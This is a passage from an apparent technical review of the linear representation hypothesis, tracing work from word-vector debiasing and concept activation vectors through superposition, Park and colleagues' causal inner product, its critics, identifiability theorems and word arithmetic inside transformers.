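After the projection, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". These words share many contexts besides gendered pronouns, and subtracting one direction leaves those similarities almost intact. A second method, GN-GloVe, was designed to confine gender to a single coordinate during training. On its vectors, clustering still matched 85.6% of the words, and the classifier got 96.5% right.

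These percentages apply to the most biased words and would probably be lower for typical ones, but they still show that a direction can measure a concept without containing all the information about it. At least some of the remaining information was linear, because the clustering algorithm separates its two groups with a flat boundary, and a direction at right angles to that boundary still distinguished most of the words. Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the direction that best fitted their ten pairs, but other directions correlated with gender remained.

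### Concept directions in hidden layers

Szegedy and colleagues compared hidden layers with word vectors as early as December 2013, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked at the images that most strongly activated single neurons in image classifiers, then did the same for random directions, which are combinations of neurons. Both sets of images seemed to have clear themes. The researchers concluded that, as with word vectors, meaning belongs to the space of activations rather than to individual neurons. However, if even random directions look meaningful, images with a shared theme are poor evidence that a chosen direction represents a particular concept.

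Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) offered a more controlled method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find a direction for "striped" in an image classifier, they:

1. collected pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures;
2. ran both sets through the network and recorded the activations at one layer;
3. trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations;
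4. took the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

They called the result a concept activation vector. It requires no matched pairs, so it works for concepts like stripes, which have no natural opposite. The first three steps are the same as training a linear probe, which others were already doing.

The next question was whether the network used the concept. If $h_k$ computes the network's score for class $k$ from the activation $a$, and $v$ is the concept activation vector, then the sensitivity of the score to the concept is

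$$S=\nabla h_k(a)\cdot v$$

A positive value means that moving the activation slightly along $v$ raises the score. If the value is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the zebra class has a score of 0.8 for stripes.

A linear classifier returns a direction for any two sets of pictures, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore trained the vector many times with different random pictures and rejected concepts whose scores didn't differ reliably from 0.5. They also trained networks on pictures with printed captions, some of them wrong, so they could check independently how much each network relied on the caption. The scores for the caption and image concepts closely tracked this reliance.

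So by 2018 researchers could find a direction for any concept they could illustrate with examples, at any layer of a network. But the method tested one concept at a time, and it didn't show whether the network's other concepts also had directions.

### "Zoom In" and the general claim

Two years later, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) made the general claim in their essay *Zoom In*. They proposed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and that they "correspond to directions". They defined a direction as any weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, including a single neuron. They called their claims deliberately speculative and compared them with three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann published in 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong.

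Part of the claim was a matter of definition. The essay's glossary describes a feature as a function of the input that gives a single number, and says that features, in the essay's usage, are directions. Evidence could support or undermine only the further claim that these directions typically respond to something meaningful.

Most of that evidence concerned individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Some neurons responded to curves at a particular angle. When the researchers generated images to activate one of these neurons as strongly as possible, the images contained curves. When they rotated a picture of a curve, one neuron stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle started. Neurons whose weights they set by hand to detect curves behaved similarly. These tests are much more thorough than judging a few generated faces, but a neuron is a special kind of direction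 because it lies along an axis of the space.

The argument for studying directions other than single neurons came mainly from cases where neurons and concepts did not match one to one. One neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Another detected cars, but in the next layer the network spread this information over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition.

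Word vectors played only a small part in the argument by Olah and colleagues, who based it on what they had seen in image classifiers. They cited the second word2vec paper in a list of earlier work on meaningful neurons.

### The evidence offered in 2022

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues listed five kinds of observation that motivated their thinking. The first was that "word embeddings appear to have directions which correspond to semantic properties", which they called a famous result by Mikolov and colleagues. The second was vector arithmetic in image generators, for which they cited Radford and colleagues. The other three were that some neurons have a clear meaning, that similar neurons occur in different networks, and that other neurons respond to unrelated things.

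The word-vector result had inspired an experiment by Radford and colleagues. The 2022 paper used it as evidence for a general claim about neural networks, but it was weaker evidence than the summary suggests. The paper wrote the king and queen example with an equals sign, although the word nearest to the sum is normally one of the words used to compute it. The study the paper cited had mainly tested grammar and had not measured a direction for gender or royalty.

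Elhage and colleagues followed the example with "but see" and a citation of Levy and Goldberg, who had rewritten the arithmetic as a sum of similarities. The preprint's 57 references include none of the later critics, such as Linzen or Rogers and colleagues. They also leave out Fournier and colleagues, whose comparison of true and shuffled pairs would have supported shared directions better than the example did. A note in the web version mentions a singular-plural direction as well as a male-female one, and grammatical relations like singular-plural did best in Fournier and colleagues' test.

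The paper gave two other theoretical reasons to expect linear representations, besides their being easy for a later layer to pick out. First, a neuron that compares its input with a template responds more strongly the better the match, so it produces a linear representation without any special design. Second, linear representations make learning more efficient, because if a feature has the same direction in every context, what a network learns about it in one context can carry over to others.

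A network could in principle store information differently. An appendix gives an example that packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into one, using a whole number $Z$ and rounding $Zx$ down:

$$t=\frac{\lfloor Zx\rfloor+y}{Z}$$

With $Z=10$, the values $x=0.37$ and $y=0.52$ become 0.352. Multiplying by 10 gives 3.52, whose whole-number part gives $x$ as roughly 0.3 and whose fractional part gives $y$ exactly. The two values don't have separate directions, because there is only one dimension. Elhage and colleagues thought networks would rarely compress values this way, because such codes are hard to learn and a network would have to unpack them before using them. They called for more experiments. Their own experiments could not show whether they were right, because their toy models assumed that each feature had a direction.

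They also said they expected linearity to be "widespread", which leaves room for exceptions. Lee and colleagues omitted this qualification when they restated the 2022 definition in their survey, writing that networks represent input features as directions.

### Separate roots

The citations don't form a single line from word2vec to the 2022 preprint *Toy Models of Superposition*. The preprint cites neither Bolukbasi and colleagues nor the paper on concept activation vectors, even though Martin Wattenberg co-wrote that paper as well as the preprint. Lee and colleagues say only that the word-vector finding "likely contributed" to the prominence of linear representations. Linear probes came from research on what information a classifier could read from each layer, and did not depend on word arithmetic.

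An older source is the theory of distributed representation. In the 1980s, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart argued that each neuron helps to encode many concepts, so researchers should study the neurons of a layer together (Bau 2024, *Geometry of Distributed Representations*). Rumelhart had also co-written the parallelogram theory of analogy in 1973, so the two traditions were not completely separate. Elhage and colleagues also compared their ideas with theories of neural coding. They knew of no established name in that field for what they called linearity, but noted that the idea of a direction in activation space was common.

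A distributed representation that simply adds concept vectors loses track of which concept plays which role. If a network adds the vectors for "dog", "bites" and "cat", it gets the same total for "dog bites cat" and "cat bites dog". Paul Smolensky's tensor product representations, from around 1990, solve this by combining the vector for each word, or filler, with a vector for its role in the sentence.

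Let "dog" be (2, 1) and "cat" (1, 3), with (1, 0) for the subject role and (0, 1) for the object role. Multiplying each filler by its role gives a small table of numbers, and adding the tables gives different results for the two sentences (leaving out the verb):

$$\text{dog bites cat}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{cat bites dog}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the first table by the subject vector returns (2, 1), which is "dog".

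Zhang and McCoy showed in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that this theory also predicts analogy arithmetic. If the subject changes from "dog" to "horse", the rest of the sentence cancels in the subtraction, so the offset is always the difference between the two fillers combined with the subject role. They trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of numbers and tested analogies such as (2, 1, 7) − (3, 1, 0) + (3, 5, 0) = (2, 5, 7). The sequence nearest the result was correct 99.2% of the time, with the premise sequences allowed as answers.

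In ModernBERT, a transformer that produces sentence embeddings, the offsets between sentences that differed only in their subject had an average cosine of 0.89. Fournier and colleagues had found an average of 0.295 for inflections in word2vec. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the sentences all followed one template and each offset came from swapping the same two words. "King" and "queen" share no word with "man" and "woman", so there is much less reason to expect their offsets to match.

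## The different claims made under the name linear representation hypothesis

People can make different claims when they say that a model represents a concept linearly. One researcher may say it after finding that two word-vector offsets match, another after training a linear probe, and a third after writing an activation as a sum. Four claims are common. The invented vectors for man (3, 1), king (5, 2), woman (2, 3) and queen (4, 4), now treated as activations, can illustrate all four.

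| Claim | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | $h_1-h_0\approx v$ for every pair of inputs that differ only in the property | woman − man and queen − king are both (−1, 2) |
| Linear readout | $w\cdot h+b$ gives the property | With $w$ = (−1, 2) and $b$ = 0, the male words score −1 and the female words 4 |
| Steering | replacing $h$ with $h+cv$ changes the property in the output and little else | Adding (−1, 2) at "king" makes the model continue with "her" instead of "his" |
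| Sum of directions | $h=m+x_1W_1+x_2W_2+\dots$ | queen = (3, 1) + (2, 1) + (−1, 2) |

In this example (−1, 2) fits all four claims, but only because the numbers are so simple. The sum of directions is the strongest claim. If it holds, switching a feature on always adds the same vector, so the offsets are constant too. Constant offsets don't guarantee such a sum, however. LRCos could recognise word classes with a linear classifier even where the offsets of individual pairs varied widely. A property can also be easy to read from an activation but have no effect on the output, if the later layers don't use it. Lee and colleagues call these separate questions the formation and the use of a representation.

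### Why a probe is not an offset

Suppose we triple the first number in every activation and have the next layer divide it by three before using it. The network's outputs stay the same, so we have only changed the coordinates. The offset from "man" to "woman" changes from (−1, 2) to (−3, 2). But to keep the readings of a probe (−1, 2) the same, we must divide its first entry by three, which makes it (−1/3, 2).

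| Word | New activation | Score with the new probe | Score with the new offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | (9, 1) | −1 | −25 |
| king | (15, 2) | −1 | −41 |
| woman | (6, 3) | 4 | −12 |
| queen | (12, 4) | 4 | −28 |

Adding the new offset to "king" still leads to "queen", but the offset no longer works as a probe, because "queen" now scores lower than "man". The new probe measures gender perfectly, but adding it to "king" gives (14.67, 4), which is closer to "king" than to "queen".

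If a matrix $A$ changes every activation from $h$ to $Ah$, an offset $v$ becomes $Av$ and a probe $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse transpose of $A$. The two rules agree only when $A$ is a rotation or reflection. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu prove that no rule can turn probes into offsets consistently in all coordinate systems unless we first choose an inner product. An inner product is a formula for measuring lengths and angles, and the ordinary dot product is one of many.

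In code, a probe and an offset are both lists of numbers, so researchers easily treat them as the same kind of thing. Yao, Li and Liu cite a 2024 study by Bhalla and colleagues that added both probe weights and steering vectors to activations and compared their directions using cosine similarity. That comparison makes sense only if the ordinary dot product is the right way to measure angles in the model.

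Yao, Li and Liu accept that training produces one particular set of numbers, and that the angles between the vectors those numbers form are facts about that model. But they argue that if a different set of numbers would compute the same function, researchers should check that the angles are stable across training runs before drawing broader conclusions from them.

### Three notions and one formula

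Park, Choe and Veitch made the best-known attempt to connect these claims in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). They distinguished a subspace notion (constant offsets), a measurement notion (linear readout) and an intervention notion (steering), and asked when the three coincide. They did not treat an activation as a sum of all its features.

They first defined a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same. Pairs of words that differ only in gender, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen", are counterfactual pairs for the concept male⇒female. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable, because a word can't be both French and Russian at once.

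The theory covers the last step of a language model, where the final activation $\lambda(x)$ for a text $x$ meets the unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$ of each possible next token $y$:

$$P(y\mid x)\propto\exp\big(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)\big)$$

This is the same log-bilinear form as skip-gram's. When we compare two tokens, the normalising term cancels:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)}=\lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

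If all male–female pairs have unembedding offsets along one direction, the dot product of that direction with the activation shows which word in a pair the model makes more likely. For example, if the offset from "king" to "queen" is (−1, 2) and the activation is (1, 1.5), the dot product is 2, so "queen" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as "king". This illustrates the theorem that links offsets to measurement, in which an offset between tokens acts as a probe on activations.

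If French text were mostly about men, an ordinary probe trained to detect French could pick up that correlation and partly measure gender, whereas a direction computed from matched word pairs would not.

Steering needs a different vector. Suppose the offset for English⇒French is (1, 1), and we want to change the gender of the next word but not its language. Adding the gender offset (−1, 2) to the activation raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 5, but it also raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by 1. Adding (−1, 1) instead raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 3 and doesn't change those of "roi" over "king", because (−1, 1) is at right angles to (1, 1). A steering vector must have a positive dot product with its own concept's offset and a dot product of zero with the offset of every separable concept.

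### The causal inner product

The gender and language offsets in this example are not at right angles under the ordinary dot product. They are at right angles if we count the product of the first entries twice, since 2 × (−1) × 1 + 2 × 1 = 0. Doubling the first entry of the gender offset gives (−2, 2), which points in the same direction as the steering vector (−1, 1).

Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as any inner product that puts separable concepts at right angles. They prove that if one exists, and there are enough separable concepts to span the space, it converts each concept's offset into its steering vector. There is no reason to expect the ordinary dot product to be a causal inner product, because training determines the vectors only through the probabilities, and those stay the same if we transform the unembeddings by $A$ and the activations by $A^{-\top}$.

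To find such an inner product, they assumed that a random word's value on one concept tells us little about its value on a separable one. Whether a random dictionary word is French, for example, shows little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This narrows the choice without settling it, and they picked the simplest remaining option:

$$\langle u,v\rangle=u^\top\,\text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,v$$

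$\text{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. Using its inverse amounts to whitening, which means rescaling the space so that these vectors spread equally in all directions.

### Tests on Llama 2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They used 27 concepts, most of them from the Bigger Analogy Test Set. Both words in a pair had to be single tokens. This excluded "princess", which the model splits into "prin" and "cess", and left 4 to 63 pairs per concept.

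For each pair, they averaged the offsets of the concept's other pairs and measured how far the pair's own offset pointed along that average. They compared the results with those for 100,000 differences between random words. The true pairs were clearly better aligned for almost every concept. The exception was thing⇒part, whose pairs, such as "bus" and "seats", showed no common direction. This failure matches the word-vector results for dictionary relations, which include part–whole pairs.

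Comparing true pairs with random ones doesn't rule out the effect of clusters, which Fournier and colleagues had controlled for three years earlier by using shuffled pairs. The positive result for country⇒capital therefore doesn't show whether the model's vectors encode which capital belongs to which country.

The measurement test applied the French⇒Spanish direction, computed from word pairs, to activations from just over 200 Wikipedia passages in each language. This direction separated the two languages, while the male⇒female direction did not. This is stronger evidence because the passages were not used to compute the direction.

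The intervention test used 15 openings that the model would continue with "king", such as "Long live the". Adding a small multiple of the male⇒female steering vector changed the most likely next word to "Queen", and a larger multiple changed it to "queen". After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the largest multiple made "woman" the most likely next word and "queen" the second most likely. The odds of "King" over "king" hardly changed, as the theory requires.

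The 15 openings add less evidence than they seem to because each repeats the same measurement. The experiment changes the final activation, where the formula makes the effect on the log-odds equal to the steering vector's dot product with queen minus king, whatever the opening. The experiment could still have failed if that dot product had been negative or if capitalisation had also changed.

Lee and colleagues add that the theorems apply only to the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers. They offer a simpler link between measurement and intervention that works at any layer. If we read a feature with the same vector $v$ that we add, then

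$$(h+cv)\cdot v=h\cdot v+c\,\lVert v\rVert^2$$

so adding the vector always raises the reading. But this is true of any vector, including a random one, and it doesn't show that the model's output will change.

### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts have no natural opposite. For example, no word differs from "dog" only in not naming an animal. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to these concepts by describing each one by the set of words it applies to.

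They required that adding the "animal" vector make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. It follows that, in the whitened space, all animal words have the same dot product with the "animal" vector, and that the vector has a length as well as a direction. It also follows that the step from a category to a subcategory is at right angles to the category's vector. If "animal" is (2, 0, 0), "mammal" could be (2, 1, 0) and "bird" (2, 0, 1). The step from "animal" to "mammal" is then (0, 1, 0) and the step from "mammal" to "bird" is (0, −1, 1), both at right angles to "animal". The members of a natural category then form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four.

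The researchers estimated vectors in Google's Gemma model for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and reported that the geometry of the vectors matched WordNet's hierarchy. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, objected that sets of words leave out the attributes that define a category, such as having feathers.

### Random vectors are nearly orthogonal too

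A more serious objection is that the same geometry appears for meaningless concepts. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) reran the 2024 study's code with new categories in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. "Joy" was at right angles to "sadness", although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Five nonsense categories, each filled with a large number of unrelated objects, showed the same right angles and simplices as the animal categories. The animal categories also showed this geometry when the researchers replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with random numbers.

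One reason is the number of dimensions. The cosine between two random vectors in $n$ dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$. For Gemma's 2,048 dimensions that is about 0.02, so nearly any two unrelated directions will look orthogonal.

Whitening is the other reason. If a model had as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could put every token at right angles to every other, and any invented hierarchy would then fit the theory. Golechha and colleagues use six tokens, a to f, and declare that a, b and c are "bleggs" and that a is also a "lant". If each category is represented by the average of its tokens' vectors, "blegg" is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and "lant" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The step between them, (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), is at right angles to "blegg", so the hierarchy fits perfectly even though the model has learned nothing about bleggs. Real models have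 fewer dimensions than tokens, so the result holds only approximately, but the experiments had also found only approximate right angles.

A control with random vectors doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Lee and colleagues discuss a comparison in which the "animal" vector is nearly orthogonal to mammal minus animal, but a random vector $r$ is not orthogonal to mammal minus $r$. This contrast is less informative than it looks because $r$ is nearly orthogonal to "mammal", so its dot product with mammal minus $r$ is about $-\lVert r\rVert^2$, which can't be zero for any $r$ of normal length.

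The objection also weakens one result from the 2023 paper. Under the causal inner product, most of the 27 concepts in Llama 2 were nearly orthogonal, but related ones were not. English⇒French overlapped with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish, but hardly at all with German⇒Spanish. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the inner product reflects meaning. But the overlapping concepts all add or subtract French words, and that alone would make their offsets overlap, even if the vectors for English, French, German and Spanish words were otherwise unrelated.

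The tests that compared true offsets with random ones, or applied a direction to new passages, don't depend on right angles, so this objection doesn't affect them. The evidence for constant offsets and linear readout in Llama 2 is therefore stronger than the evidence for the geometry between concepts. Golechha and colleagues also object that a single word pair can't identify a concept, and this does apply to the offsets. "King" and "queen", for example, differ in gender, but they also start with different letters and name neighbouring playing cards. It is also unclear how to find one-word pairs for concepts such as truthfulness or sycophancy, which safety researchers most want to detect.

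### Strong and weak forms

All four claims leave open how many features they cover. Researchers had good evidence that networks represent some features as directions, but they were planning work that would succeed only if networks represented all features that way. One such plan was to list every feature in a model and check whether each was safe. Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* in response to these plans.

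Finding more directions does not close this gap. Smith gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that chooses its moves partly by searching through possible continuations. It may choose one move over another because of the outcome of a long search, with no internal variable that represents the reason. Smith calls such knowledge tacit. If language models have tacit knowledge, even a complete list of their directions would not include it.

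Smith also distinguished the strong form from the assumption that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. A network might use a direction to count the steps of an internal procedure. That would fit the strong form, but nobody could interpret the direction from the model's inputs and outputs alone.

The strong form is at least falsifiable. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including recurrent networks that store a token's position in concentric layers and language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Whether the circle is a counterexample depends on the definition of linearity, since Olah proposed in 2024 that a linear feature can have more than one dimension. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that its title would have been better with "is wrong" than with "could be wrong".

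One well-established direction is enough to make the weak form true. Smith conceded in a comment that the evidence for it shows only that more than zero things have linear representations. The weak form is true, but it gives no reason to expect that the next feature someone looks for will be a direction.

Lee and colleagues describe two problems this causes. First, researchers may use the same name for different features. For example, Park and colleagues studied gender as the difference between "king" and "queen", while a 2024 study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses. A result about one of these features doesn't establish the same result for the other. Second, developers keep replacing the models, and evidence about Llama 2 may not hold for a successor with different training data or a different architecture.

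### Making the claim testable

Lee and colleagues propose that anyone who invokes the hypothesis should name four things: the model, the layer, the feature and the data. The feature has to include a rule for labelling each input, a measure of error and the largest error allowed, $\varepsilon$. The feature then has a linear representation at that layer if some matrix $W$ and vector $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[\ell\big(W h(x)+b,\;y(x)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

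Here $h(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, $y(x)$ is the correct label, $\ell$ measures the error, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data $\mathcal D$. The claim that the model uses the representation has a separate condition. If researchers alter the representation in a specified way, the model's output must change accordingly.

The claim that Llama 2 represents language linearly is hard to test because it is compatible with almost any result. A more specific claim is easier to test, such as "A linear probe on the last layer of Llama 2 7B can tell French from Spanish Wikipedia passages with less than 5% error." How the feature is defined can also affect the result. In a model trained on the board game Othello, for instance, a linear probe's success depended on how researchers described the pieces.

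The proposal covers one feature at a time, so it can't express the claim that a whole activation is only a sum of features. It also doesn't specify when to choose $\varepsilon$. A researcher could measure 12% error and then set $\varepsilon$ at 15%, which would meet the definition without a test that the hypothesis could have failed.

When a claim was made therefore matters as much as how it was worded. From here on, a claim is called an advance prediction only if someone wrote it down before the test and a definite result would have counted against it. A method that works is useful, but it doesn't meet this standard if its users would have kept the hypothesis whatever the result.

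Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts and found no direction for one of them, the thing⇒part relation. If they had predicted beforehand that all 27 would have a direction, this result would have refuted the prediction. They reported it as an exception instead, and the general hypothesis was unaffected. Smith suggested a test that the strong form of the hypothesis could more easily fail. It uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If a model has one true set of features, a large enough autoencoder should settle on that set. Smith knew of no evidence that this happens, even in toy models.

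## Whether theory about shallow word models applies to transformers

The theorems about word vectors cover models with no hidden layer, but transformers have many. There was still some reason, given the word-vector research, to expect transformers to represent properties as directions. Both kinds of model end by turning dot products into probabilities with a softmax, the exponential formula given earlier for skip-gram. Each transformer layer applies a matrix to the residual stream and adds its output back in, so it can easily detect or write a property that lies along a direction. Both kinds of model also learn from the same text, in which "are" follows plurals more often than singulars.

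These arguments all have gaps. The dot product uses only the last activation and doesn't constrain how earlier layers compute it. Because each layer reads activations through a matrix, directions are convenient, but the nonlinear part of a layer can decode other formats. Skip-gram approximates a table of how often pairs of words occur together, while a transformer learns what follows an entire passage, and most long passages occur only once. Because "king" has a different activation in every text, it isn't obvious what should replace the offset between two words.

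The recurrent network from 2013 was one encouraging precedent because it had a hidden layer and still showed the effect, although the tests used its input vectors rather than its hidden state.

### Models that make the same predictions

In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved that if two language models give the same probability to every possible next token after every text, their last activations must match up to a linear transformation. This result bears on whether a direction in one model also exists in the other.

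Write $f(x)$ for the last activation after a text $x$ and $g(y)$ for the unembedding vector of token $y$, with primes for the second model. The models agree on how much likelier "queen" is than "king", and the logarithm of that ratio is a dot product, so

$$f'(x)\cdot\big(g'(\text{queen})-g'(\text{king})\big)=f(x)\cdot\big(g(\text{queen})-g(\text{king})\big)$$

Every other pair of tokens gives a similar equation. In a space with $n$ dimensions, $n$ pairs are enough to solve for $f'(x)$, as long as no pair's offset is a linear combination of the others. The solution is $f'(x)=Mf(x)$, with the same matrix $M$ for every text. Roeder and colleagues call the requirement of $n$ independent offsets the diversity condition and consider it mild. Llama 2, for example, has about eight times as many tokens as dimensions.

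A similar proof covers the unembedding vectors. Multiplying by an invertible matrix can change lengths and angles, but it keeps parallel offsets parallel. So if one model has parallel offsets for plurals, the other must have them too. Real models never agree exactly, but in experiments their representations came closer to this ideal with more data, larger networks and longer training.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and allows the two models to have different numbers of dimensions. The matrix then connects only the parts of the vectors that affect predictions. The other parts can differ in any way, so offsets may be parallel in one model but not in the other. If a linear property depends only on the parts that affect predictions, it holds in all models with the same predictions or in none.

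These results don't explain why any model has parallel offsets to begin with, but Marconato and colleagues also proved exactly what parallel offsets require. Within the part of the space that affects predictions, queen minus king is parallel to woman minus man if and only if there is a nonzero constant $\beta$ such that, for every text $x$,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)}=\beta\,\log\frac{P(\text{woman}\mid x)}{P(\text{man}\mid x)}$$

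This resembles the ratio condition for word vectors, but with whole texts instead of single context words. If $\beta$ is 1, a text that makes "woman" twice as likely as "man" must also make "queen" twice as likely as "king".

Real language breaks this rule. After "The most powerful piece in chess is the", "queen" is far more likely than "king", but "woman" is not more likely than "man" to the same degree. In a model that predicts such text well, the offsets for these pairs can therefore be at best roughly parallel, and only measurement can show how close to parallel they are.

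### Log-odds and gradient descent

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, tried to explain why training on next-token prediction would align offsets. They describe each token by a list of yes-or-no concepts and assume no two tokens have the same list. A text settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender, so the next word could be "king" or "queen".

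Their first theorem covers texts that leave gender open. It assumes the model has learned the same odds of female to male for all such texts, whatever the other concepts are. The argument already given for word vectors then implies that queen minus king equals woman minus man, at least in the part of the space that the activations for those texts cover.

The theorem also has the same weakness as its word-vector counterpart. The odds are equal if the concepts are independent, for instance if women are as common among royalty as among commoners. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strict requirement for real language.

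Their second theorem, which doesn't require equal odds, concerns texts that establish gender, after which words of the wrong gender should have zero probability. A softmax can't produce exactly zero, so training can always reduce the error a little further by making the offset longer.

In the simplest case, texts that call for a female word have one activation, $w_1$, and texts that call for a male word have another, $w_0$. If $v$ is the offset from a male word to its female counterpart, training tries to minimise

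$$e^{-v\cdot w_1}+e^{v\cdot w_0}$$

It does this by gradient descent, a long series of small steps that each reduce the error. Suppose $w_1$ is (1, 1) and $w_0$ is (−1, 1), and the offsets start in quite different directions, with queen minus king at (1, 2) and woman minus man at (1, −1). Each step increases an offset's first number and moves its second number towards zero. When the first numbers have reached 5, the offsets are about (5, 0.07) and (5, −0.02), which are one degree apart. They converge because the final direction depends only on $w_1$ and $w_0$, which are the same for both pairs.

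If training also adjusts the activations, the offsets also align with $w_1-w_0$, provided that all these vectors start out orthogonal and equal in length. A direction computed from word pairs would then match one computed from activations, though the two need not match in general.

Jiang and colleagues simulated this with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen probabilities, and found that unembedding offsets for the same concept had average cosines of 0.97 or more. They also tested whether the two kinds of direction match in Llama 2 by comparing the average difference between sentences and their translations with offsets from word pairs. Matching concepts, such as French–Spanish in both, were more closely aligned than unrelated ones, but much less closely than in the simulations. The test ignored the sign of the cosine, so it would also have counted opposite directions as aligned.

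The theory leaves out most of the transformer by treating activations as separate entries in a lookup table, which training can move freely. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, make the same simplification when they extend the matrix factorisation argument to next-token prediction. In their account, the model in effect factorises a table of which words ever follow which texts, and learns the strongest patterns first, as word2vec does. Part of their analysis also assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens, but Llama 2 has fewer. Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure doesn't depend on the architecture, but this follows only if the real layers can put each activation wherever training would push it.

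### The gap between the middle and last layers

None of these theorems applies to the middle layers, where linear structure is usually clearest. In the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, probing and steering for sentiment worked best in the middle layers and less well in later ones. In a study of traits such as sycophancy and truthfulness, both methods worked best at the 15th of 28 layers. By contrast, researchers have most often found nonlinear representations in the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

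The proofs don't cover the network's earlier layers, because they rely on the dot product at the end. A model could encode a property nonlinearly in its middle layers, decode it later, and make exactly the same predictions as a model that represented the property as a direction in every layer.

Part of the mismatch may come from the choice of concepts. The theorems link directions to differences between possible next tokens, such as "king" and "queen". Whether a film review is favourable is a property of the text so far, and the last activation has to encode it only if it affects the next token. This could explain why such directions fade towards the final layer, but not why the middle layers use them. The main argument for why they do is still that later layers can easily read directions.

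### Word arithmetic inside language models

The part of a transformer most like word2vec is its table of input embeddings, which no layer has processed yet. In *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda averaged the offsets between countries and their capitals in a language model's embeddings. The average explained 18.58% of the variance for countries he had left out, compared with 0.25% for a random vector.

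Earlier measurements suggest that the figure for real word2vec vectors is about 20%, rather than closer to 100% as Nanda expected. Fournier and colleagues found that offsets for factual relations in word2vec had an average cosine of 0.198 with one another. When the average cosine is 0.2, the mean of many offsets explains only about 20% of the variance of a new one. By this rough comparison, the language model's embeddings were about as regular as word2vec's. Nanda didn't test shuffled pairs, so the part that the offsets share may lead only from countries in general to capitals in general.

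After the first layers, activations encode much more than a word's meaning. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) gives the example of "boat", which is a vehicle but also a lowercase word that starts with "b" and rhymes with "coat". The paper argues that word2vec-style arithmetic works in language models only within the part of the space that represents meaning. For surface properties such as a word's first letter, arithmetic was much more accurate in a different part of the space than in the full activations.

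Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for additions that a model performs itself. They applied the unembedding to the residual stream after each of the 24 layers of GPT-2 Medium, as if that layer were the last. When they asked for the capital of Poland, the top token was "Poland" for several layers, then switched to "Warsaw" at layer 19. That layer's feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, produced the switch.

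They saved the vector that this network had added and reused it in text that had nothing to do with capitals. One text repeated "table mug free China", so the model was about to produce "China" again. They replaced the output of the feed-forward networks in the last six layers with the saved vector. They also did this with vectors for capitalising a word and for putting a verb in the past tense.

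| Task | Correct answer became the top token | Vector had no real effect |
|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Capitalising | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

Even when the correct capital didn't reach the top, it tended to rise. On average it went from roughly tenth place to third.

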